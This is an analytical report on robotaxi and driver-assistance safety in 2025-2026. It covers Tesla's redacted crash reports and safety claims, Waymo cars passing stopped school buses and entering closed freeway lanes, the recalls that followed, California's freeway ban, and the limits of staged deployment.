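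Speeding near schools may be more serious. In September a member of the public sent NHTSA three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency is deciding whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes and estimates that there are about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis. That is the best public figure for the fleet's size, but it is rough because the agency gives the same estimate for Cybercabs alone.

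### What the public could read

For much of the robotaxi service's first year, the public could learn that a Tesla robotaxi had crashed but not what it had been doing, because Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narratives in its crash reports, as NHTSA's order allows. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted such details (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked why NHTSA allowed this, since the agency's chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims.

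Waymo and Zoox compete with each other and with Tesla, yet their crash narratives are readable. This weakens the argument that a few sentences about a crash would reveal trade secrets.

By November 2026, the previously redacted narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes had become readable. In two of the five crashes under remote control, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the form's field for this, so only the narrative showed that a human was driving. Reports on private cars still seem to be redacted. That same month, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged, and those records were redacted.

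### The names

California's DMV used its power over advertising to challenge Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 an administrative judge ruled that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive. Tesla faced a temporary halt to its sales in the state, its largest American market, but had avoided it by February 2026, according to Claims Journal.

Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Neither step changed how the cars drive. Still, the threat to sales led Tesla to change its marketing within about two months, whereas it had gone years without adopting the NTSB's recommendations, which carried no penalty.

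### Tesla's safety case

Tesla maintains that its software prevents far more crashes than it causes. Its finance chief has called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. If either figure were roughly right, more people would die if the release of FSD were slowed.

In their letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, the senators identify two flaws that Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures also had. Tesla compared its air-bag crashes with a broader national category, this time crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and its data can miss crashes that break the car's communications. The senators also object that Tesla compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. Tesla counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact,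 while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.

The five-second rule probably matters least, because a driver who takes over more than five seconds before a potential crash usually has time to avoid it. The mismatched crash categories and Tesla's newer cars could account for much of the claimed advantage, but they do not show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver.

Critics' figures need the same care. Motorhead counts 950 air-bag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and says they rose faster than mileage. But crashes are more common off highways, and the share of miles driven there rose from 36 to 42 per cent. If Tesla has fixed its crash reporting, that could also have raised the count.

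Some accusations against the software have also failed. In June 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, and early reports said the driver had been using driver assistance (The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026)). Investigators later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator (Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026)). In July NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)).

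### Whether Tesla slowed down

Tesla expanded its robotaxi service in stages. It started with a dozen cars and human observers, and told NHTSA that it would add Cybercabs gradually. Tesla was more cautious than when it released Autopilot, and this may have kept the early crashes minor.

But there is no public sign that Tesla paused or reversed any of this expansion because of a crash or an investigation between 2024 and 2026. NHTSA's count of cars with FSD rose almost ninefold between the recall of February 2023 and March 2026. By then, the agency was investigating how the system handles glare and red lights, but no regulator had ordered Tesla to stop. The clearest case of Tesla holding back is still from early 2023, when it temporarily stopped adding new FSD customers.

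## Waymo: robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

By the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving themselves about two million miles a week, roughly the total distance Tesla's driverless robotaxis had covered by September 2026. That autumn, cameras in Atlanta and Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

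The cars hit nobody while passing the buses. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software fault, installed a fix in every car within eight weeks of the first event it knew of, and filed a recall. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses after that, though apparently less often.

### A rule against blocking buses

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December and covering 3,067 cars. It had designed the cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. According to Waymo, this feature caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

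An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the planning software assigns a penalty of 100 to passing a school bus with its stop arm out, and a penalty of 150 to blocking a priority vehicle, multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking one. If the prediction software puts that probability at 10 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting is 15, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises the probability to 80 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting becomes 120, so the car passes the bus illegally, even though the engineers changed neither of the assigned penalties.

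"Misaligned" is a reasonable word for this because the car had detected the bus and could have stayed where it was, but moved off to pursue a goal that Waymo had given it. A failure of competence came first, though, as the software apparently predicted that a bus letting children off was going to drive on. Similar goals had caused trouble at two other companies. Zoox's cars crossed lane lines to avoid blocking junctions, and a Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over to get out of traffic.

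Waymo's update was meant to stop the software from prioritizing moving out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is more reliable than correcting the prediction alone, since some predictions will always be wrong.

A change to one part of Waymo's software altered the effect of another part that engineers had left alone. A company that opens in a new city expects surprises and can watch for them, but this happened where the cars already drove, with the same roads and buses as before. Cruise's collision with a bus in 2023 had also followed an update. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that if the behaviour was new, Waymo had driven its earlier safe miles with different software, so those miles did not predict how its cars would act around school buses.

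The August release can't explain all the violations. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May. Austin's recordings begin in the first week of classes, around 19 August, about a month before Waymo deployed the release widely. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven either had another cause or had not reached Waymo as citations.

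Some of the Austin videos also show a car passing the first of a bus's two stop arms before stopping abruptly, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That looks more like late recognition than a decision to get out of the way. Waymo wrote that its engineers had been analysing "increased rates" of such events, which implies that there had been some before. It also wrote that its update included other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

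### Who noticed first

School bus cameras made Austin's earliest recordings of Waymo vehicles passing illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains that every bus has cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop arm is out, and that the district mails a ticket to the registered owner, in this case Waymo LLC. The district did not see a pattern at first because its bus drivers had reported nothing and it was also mailing tickets to human drivers, more than 6,700 from August onwards.

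A phone video from Atlanta made the problem public. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped bus there on 22 September from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo told reporters that the bus had been blocking the driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children. Poor visibility may explain why the car set off, but it is a weaker excuse for driving past the stop arm afterwards.

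NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media coverage. It reasoned that other such incidents had very probably happened already because Waymo was driving so many miles. The Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school police to review their own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By the end of October they had found 12 violations.

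On the same day as the Atlanta video, Waymo's field monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's arm had folded back. Nobody issued a citation. Waymo does not name the city in its filing, and says it determined only later that this was the first known event caused by the fault. It is unclear whether anyone at the company recognized a problem in September.

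| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software | 33 before |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly | About 7 before |
| 22 September | First known event; Atlanta video | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation | 25 |
| 29 October | Austin's school district writes to Waymo | 37 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix | 38 |
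| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the fix | 44 |
| 17 November | Every affected car has the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |

The committee approved the fix one day after the district wrote to demand immediate action and $2,100 in unpaid fines. In its filing, Waymo credits an internal analysis and does not mention the letter. The analysis must have started before the letter, because the engineers found the cause and developed the software changes during October. It is unclear whether they would have looked as hard without the Atlanta video. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but Waymo's answer isn't public.

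Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a car. Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, had no documented violations around its school buses. The cars may have behaved well there, or nobody may have been recording them.

### The request to stop at school hours

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that it had made "certain software updates" to improve its cars' behaviour around school buses. It had begun installing the fix that day, and some cars ran the old software for up to another 12 days. The district's cameras recorded at least five more violations after the letter. In one, on 14 November, a car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then drove on while the student was still in the road.

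Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November with a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. They also wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The evidence did not yet support that, because the latest recorded violation had happened three days before the update was complete. But Waymo had encouraged the misunderstanding by writing as if the update were already finished.

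Waymo refused. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) quotes the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Waymo told reporters that the updates had meaningfully improved its cars' performance. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations and that it would not suspend service. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, added that none of the events had involved a collision and that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

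The comparison with human drivers is hard to check. Human drivers pass stopped school buses about 42 million times a year, according to one estimate from a national association of school transport directors, but by Koopman's rough calculation Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Settling the question requires knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked the company for that figure on 3 December.

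Koopman also cites a figure from Austin, where only about 2 per cent of the people ticketed offend again. This counts against Waymo because a ticket can change how a human drives the next day, while every Waymo car with the same software has the same fault until engineers rewrite that software.

Waymo also argued that its cars would see a child in time. It told reporters that the cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path, and it wrote in the recall filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had kept working. Tesla had defended its rolling stops in much the same way. The argument is weaker near a school bus, because a child can step out from in front of the bus, where a passing car's driver or sensors can't see them.

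The restriction the district requested would have taken Waymo's Austin fleet off the road for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety operators in the cars or using bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from stopped buses.

A restriction would also have done more good if Waymo had imposed it before the district asked for one. By 30 October, 18 days before it finished fixing its cars, Waymo knew the cause and knew that its cars still had the fault. An update had caused the trouble, so Waymo had a good reason to install the fix gradually, but that was also a reason to keep the cars away from school buses in the meantime. In 2026, after trouble on freeways, the same committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and deal with the causes, according to a recall filing published by NHTSA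 (2026).

Nobody ordered Waymo to stop. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped driving at school hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after reviewing figures on how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. The district could issue $300 tickets. Koopman found no sign that Texas had penalized Waymo in any other way, and argues that a human driver who had passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. He proposes a points system for driverless fleets that would force a company to stop driving or narrow its operating limits after repeated violations.

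Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo to stay off the road at the start and end of the school day. The company kept expanding. In November 2025 it announced plans to enter Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and in 2026 its service area in Austin reached 140 square miles.

### Violations after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars, one of them passed a stopped bus in Austin whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. In early December the district offered Waymo its car park and seven buses of different makes for a test. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue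 to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 19 December a car drove past a waiting bus as a child prepared to cross the street to board it.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, up from 19 in November. Its cameras had recorded about 1.5 a week before the fix. In the next two months they recorded five, or a little under one per school week, excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Waymo had fixed only part of the problem.

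One of the five, on 12 January 2026, had a cause that the recall did not address. The NTSB, which opened an investigation later that month, reconstructed the incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m. a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

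The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another human driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, which supports Waymo's point that people break this law too.

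The software correctly kept the car stopped until it received the assistant's answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the earlier conflict between goals had returned. But Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer from a person in another state could send the car past the bus. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave that answer. A stricter design could keep the car waiting whenever its own sensors detected a stop arm, whatever the assistant replied, but the car would be stuck if the sensors were wrong. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and when a car could pass one.

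Two days after the East Oltorf case, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. On 25 March, another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding, and the NTSB added that case to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

### A child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January, the day the NTSB began investigating the school bus cases, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car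 braked but hit her with its right front corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The car stopped almost immediately and stayed where it was. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo did better on all these points than Cruise had in San Francisco.

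Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quick reaction spared her a much worse injury. But the comparison covers only the moments after she began to emerge. NHTSA is also examining whether the car should have been going more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby at drop-off time. The speed limit where it hit her was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

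### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It also closed the investigation it had begun in October 2025. The query covers 2,895 cars, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts at nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix.

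This does not mean the fix made the cars worse. The cars had run the faulty software widely for only about two months before the fix was complete, whereas NHTSA had data from nearly a year of later driving, when many more people were watching for violations. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents in each period and the number of school buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the filing marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The only incidents the filing lists openly are eight citations from Austin.

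Austin's own figures instead show fewer violations after the fix, with 19 before it and five in the two months after. Many of NHTSA's later incidents must therefore come from elsewhere, such as other cities, later months or Waymo's own records. Waymo's records are a likely source, because NHTSA had asked the company for every case it knew of in which a car had allegedly passed a bus with its stop arm out, whether or not anyone had issued a ticket.

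Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The two accounts do not conflict, because a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a ticket. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras. At the previous autumn's pace, those cameras would have caught about 30 violations in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. The lack of citations is much weaker evidence in Atlanta, where a report depends on somebody seeing the car.

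## Waymo: floods, closed freeway lanes and two pauses, 2026

In November 2025, the month it finished installing its school bus fix, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. That year the service covered freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This was a planned expansion of Waymo's operating limits. California's DMV also approved a larger territory for the cars on 21 November, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

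Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways, because they have no crosswalks, traffic lights or oncoming turns, but their higher speeds make them difficult. A car going 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second and needs roughly 300 feet to stop with firm braking. On a quiet street, a robotaxi that cannot interpret a scene can stop and request remote assistance, but stopping in a freeway lane creates a hazard.

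Waymo expands in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto. Its California permits had allowed speeds of up to 65 mph since 2022. It is unclear how many closed lanes the cars encountered in testing before the freeway launch. They probably encountered some, since TNW calls construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways". The earliest entry into a closed freeway that Waymo later reported happened about five months after the launch.

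### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The perception system had worked, so the cause seems to be an unsafe design. On faster roads, Waymo's software could slow the car for a possible flood without stopping it. Some such rule is necessary, because a car that stops for every large puddle may cause a crash behind it, but this rule let the car drive into water where it could lose control.

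That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The company filed the recall on 6 May, covering 3,791 cars, while it was still developing the final software remedy. NHTSA told Waymo to amend the recall report because it did not describe that remedy.

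The interim measure required Waymo to predict where floods would occur, but it did not require the software to judge water depth correctly. It also protected people while the engineers worked. Waymo had taken no such step for school buses the previous autumn.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Also on 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing a problem in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps before the cars arrived. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of and responded to closures. Waymo did not state in the filing where the restriction applied or when it ended, but its cars were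 driving on Bay Area freeways four weeks later.

Better information about planned closures could keep the cars away from the closures Waymo knew about, but it would not help a car that reached a closure and failed to recognize it. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of these cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as it neared a lane merge (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit.

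The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May in several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). Waymo made this decision itself, one day after the Bay Area entries. It said it had notified state and federal regulators, according to SelfDrivingCars360. The federal crash-reporting order covers only crashes, so the main public record of the 13 entries is the recall filing, which NHTSA received in June, two months after the first entry.

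In that filing, Waymo said the driving system may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognize the construction zone, or doing both. A car was misaligned only if it recognized the cones and drove between them anyway to avoid something it ranked as worse.

Waymo did not name the other hazards, but one could be a lorry following closely as the car approaches a merge. Braking hard might cause a collision, while the lane beyond the cones is empty. If the software assigns too small a penalty to crossing a line of cones, it will rate the closed lane as the safest place on the road, even though people may be working a few hundred feet further along it. In that case, as with the school buses, a goal that sounds cautious would have outweighed a rule that protects people on foot.

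Waymo described the Phoenix entries only as failures to recognize signs. For the Bay Area, it listed two causes joined by "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars misread the scene and how many made the wrong choice.

### The repair in June

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo's report to NHTSA was dated 12 June, when the remedy was still in development, according to the agency's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The company began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the pause began. By 29 June, every car capable of driving without an operator had the update.

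The new software recognized construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It slowed the car when it detected that the car might already be inside a zone, and improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote assistance do more for a car that had entered one.

This was a sensible design, because a car that missed the cones might still notice the construction equipment around it and slow down. It also suggests that Waymo expected some cars to enter closed lanes despite the repair. Waymo's filing gave no test results and no estimate of how often an updated car would still do so. The company resumed freeway driving four days before the last cars had the update. It controls which roads each car may use, so it could have kept cars without the update off freeways,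 but it did not report whether it had.

### Closed lanes again

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Wilkins reports that Waymo's November recall filing listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, involving both its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. In June only the fifth generation could drive on freeways without an operator, so Waymo had evidently extended this to the sixth generation since then. It had also added two regions to its freeway service after the original launch. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists Miami and Austin among the five areas served.

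On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press. The next day the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its filing.

Also on 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars slow down across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Potter describes a widely circulated video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. On 9 November, three days after the software update, three more Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed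 with cones.

| | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-lane entries Waymo reported | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Driving systems involved | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generations |
| Waymo's response before the pause | Freeway restriction after the Phoenix entries | Software update on 6 November |
| Who stopped freeway rides | Waymo, on 19 May | The DMV in California, on 11 November; Waymo elsewhere, by 17 November |
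| Return to freeways | From 25 June | None by the end of November |

The similar totals do not show that the June repair had no effect, because Waymo's cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, with a larger fleet and two more regions. No published account of the November filing mentions a car entering a closed lane in the roughly 14 weeks between the return on 25 June and 1 October. The repair may have worked for the kinds of closure that Waymo had studied and failed on others. A later software release may also have weakened it, just as a release in August 2025 had changed the cars' behaviour around school buses. Either way, 14 weeks without a reported entry did not show that the fault was gone. It would take a statistical calculation to say how many miles without an entry would be enough.

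Waymo attributed the autumn entries to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. It did not mention the ranking of hazards in this explanation, so the June update may have dealt with that problem, but the explanation is too brief to be sure.

Waymo was also slower to stop than it had been in the spring. In May it paused after seven entries in one day. In the autumn it apparently kept its freeway service open through eight incidents over five weeks and relied on a software update. The incidents may have seemed less urgent because they were more spread out. But Waymo had paused in May until it could identify and deal with the causes, and each new entry was evidence that it had not fully done so.

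### The order of 11 November

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. The order restricted the company's commercial and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo could still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The department had gained the power to restrict permits in this way only in April.

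The department found that the freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the latest incidents came after the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the 18 May entries (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department set no date for the service to return. Waymo must first show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

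The order became public on 17 November, six days after it took effect. That day Waymo said it had "also temporarily restricted freeway operations across our other operating markets", but did not say when.

Freeway rides probably continued outside California for at least part of those six days. The order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, and Potter places the wider pause "days after" the department's finding. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, dates the wider pause to Wednesday 18 November, but Waymo described it as already in place the day before, so it must have begun earlier. The date matters because, if the cars could not reliably recognize a closed lane near Burlingame, Waymo had little reason to trust them to recognize one in Phoenix.

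### Two recalls on one day

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars.

Waymo was still working on a final software fix for the recall over closed freeway lanes when Rivers reported on the recalls on 30 November. As with the flooded roads, the interim remedy was a restriction, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

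The other recall concerned how cars responded to police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer at a junction, then temporarily lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. The fault meant that a car signalled to stop might not stay stopped. The software apparently stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of view, whereas a human driver would remember it. Uber's software had likewise discarded earlier observations before the Tempe crash.

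Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, so the recall publicly recorded a repair already made. Waymo described the repair as being for junctions, so it may not cover a patrol car holding back traffic on a freeway. The DMV's conditions cover that situation because they require proof that the cars respond safely to emergency vehicles.

### Whether the hazard was imminent

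Waymo's main defence was that nobody had been hurt. It reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's closed-lane events, which it called "largely isolated incidents". It could also point out that it had paused its freeway service in May, and again outside California in November, without being ordered to, and that NHTSA had not compelled it to file the recalls. Its service on city streets continued as normal.

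The lack of collisions is evidence of safety, but 11 entries are too few to show that such entries are safe. If one in ten ended in a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 would still be about 31 per cent (0.9^11). This calculation also treats the entries as independent, but three cars that drive into the same closure on one day provide less evidence than three separate cases. A collision in a construction zone could also be unusually serious, because workers on foot rely on the cones to keep traffic away.

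"Isolated" is harder to defend, because Waymo reported 24 entries in seven months in its own filings, in more than one region and both before and after a repair. Waymo also claims 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer serious ones, but these figures are averages over all its driverless miles and could hide a serious problem in one uncommon situation. They better support the department's decision to leave the cars on city streets.

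Waymo deserves some credit for its voluntary steps, particularly the May pause, which it ordered within a day. But companies must declare safety defects, so Waymo had less choice over the recalls than "voluntary" implies. Its November pause outside California also came only after the state had acted.

The department issued the order because Waymo's cars had repeated a known fault, driving into closed freeway lanes, after the company had tried to fix it. Three cars did so again within three days of the latest update. The department's finding was reasonable on that evidence, and its order was narrow, since it removed the cars only from the roads where the fault had appeared. People also drive into closed lanes, and Waymo might have a lower rate per freeway mile, but that would not change the reason for the order.

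### A growing fleet

Waymo's fleet grew throughout this period. The counts in its recall filings seem inconsistent because they cover different cars and end on different dates:

- The flood recall covers 3,791 cars of both generations, built up to 20 April.
- The June freeway recall covers 3,871 cars built up to 19 May, all fifth-generation. This is the source of the figure "nearly 4,000" in press reports.
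- The recalls of 19 November cover 4,488 cars of both generations.

The flood recall and the November recalls give the fairest comparison of fleet size, because each covers both generations. Their totals imply that Waymo added about 700 cars, or 18 per cent, in seven months. The 2,895 cars in NHTSA's school bus query are about 65 per cent of the fleet by the November count, less than the "nearly three quarters" in one press report.

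Waymo continued to enter new markets despite the freeway pauses. In June, with its cars still off the freeways, it was planning to expand to more than 20 cities that year, including London and Tokyo, and had just introduced a $29.99 monthly subscription for frequent riders. By mid-November it was operating in 13 areas by its own count, or 15 cities by Paoletto's. Unlike Cruise, which lost its whole driverless business in California when the DMV suspended its permits in 2023, Waymo lost only its freeway trips. It could therefore keep earning fares and adding cars while its engineers worked on the fault.

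## How much staged deployment can detect

In 2026 Waymo kept adding cars while its engineers repaired faults that the cars already on the road had exposed. This is staged deployment: a company releases a system to more cars, places or conditions step by step, and uses what happens to find and fix faults. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Early failures do little harm, because only a few cars are driving, in fairly easy conditions.
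2. Someone notices the failures.
3. Engineers can find the cause.
4. The fix works.
5. The company waits for evidence that the fix works before it expands.

Companies can learn some things only on public roads. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale driving can settle how safe a car is, but that driving at that scale is hard to justify while the car's safety is uncertain. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose that a company begin with so little driving that the risk is acceptable. Each period without a mishap then supports somewhat more driving in the next.

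### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

RAND, an American policy research institute, has made the best-known case against waiting too long to release autonomous cars. Its *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared selling the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average American driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

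Safer cars would save many lives because so many people die on the roads, about 35,200 in the United States in 2015. If cars that were 10 per cent safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent roughly 350 deaths a year.

But a company would first have to know that its cars were 10 per cent safer. In *Driving to Safety*, an earlier RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars must drive to demonstrate an improvement in the death rate with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement takes more than 11 billion miles. Their formula gives about 51 billion miles for 10 per cent, so no developer could show before release that its cars were that much safer.

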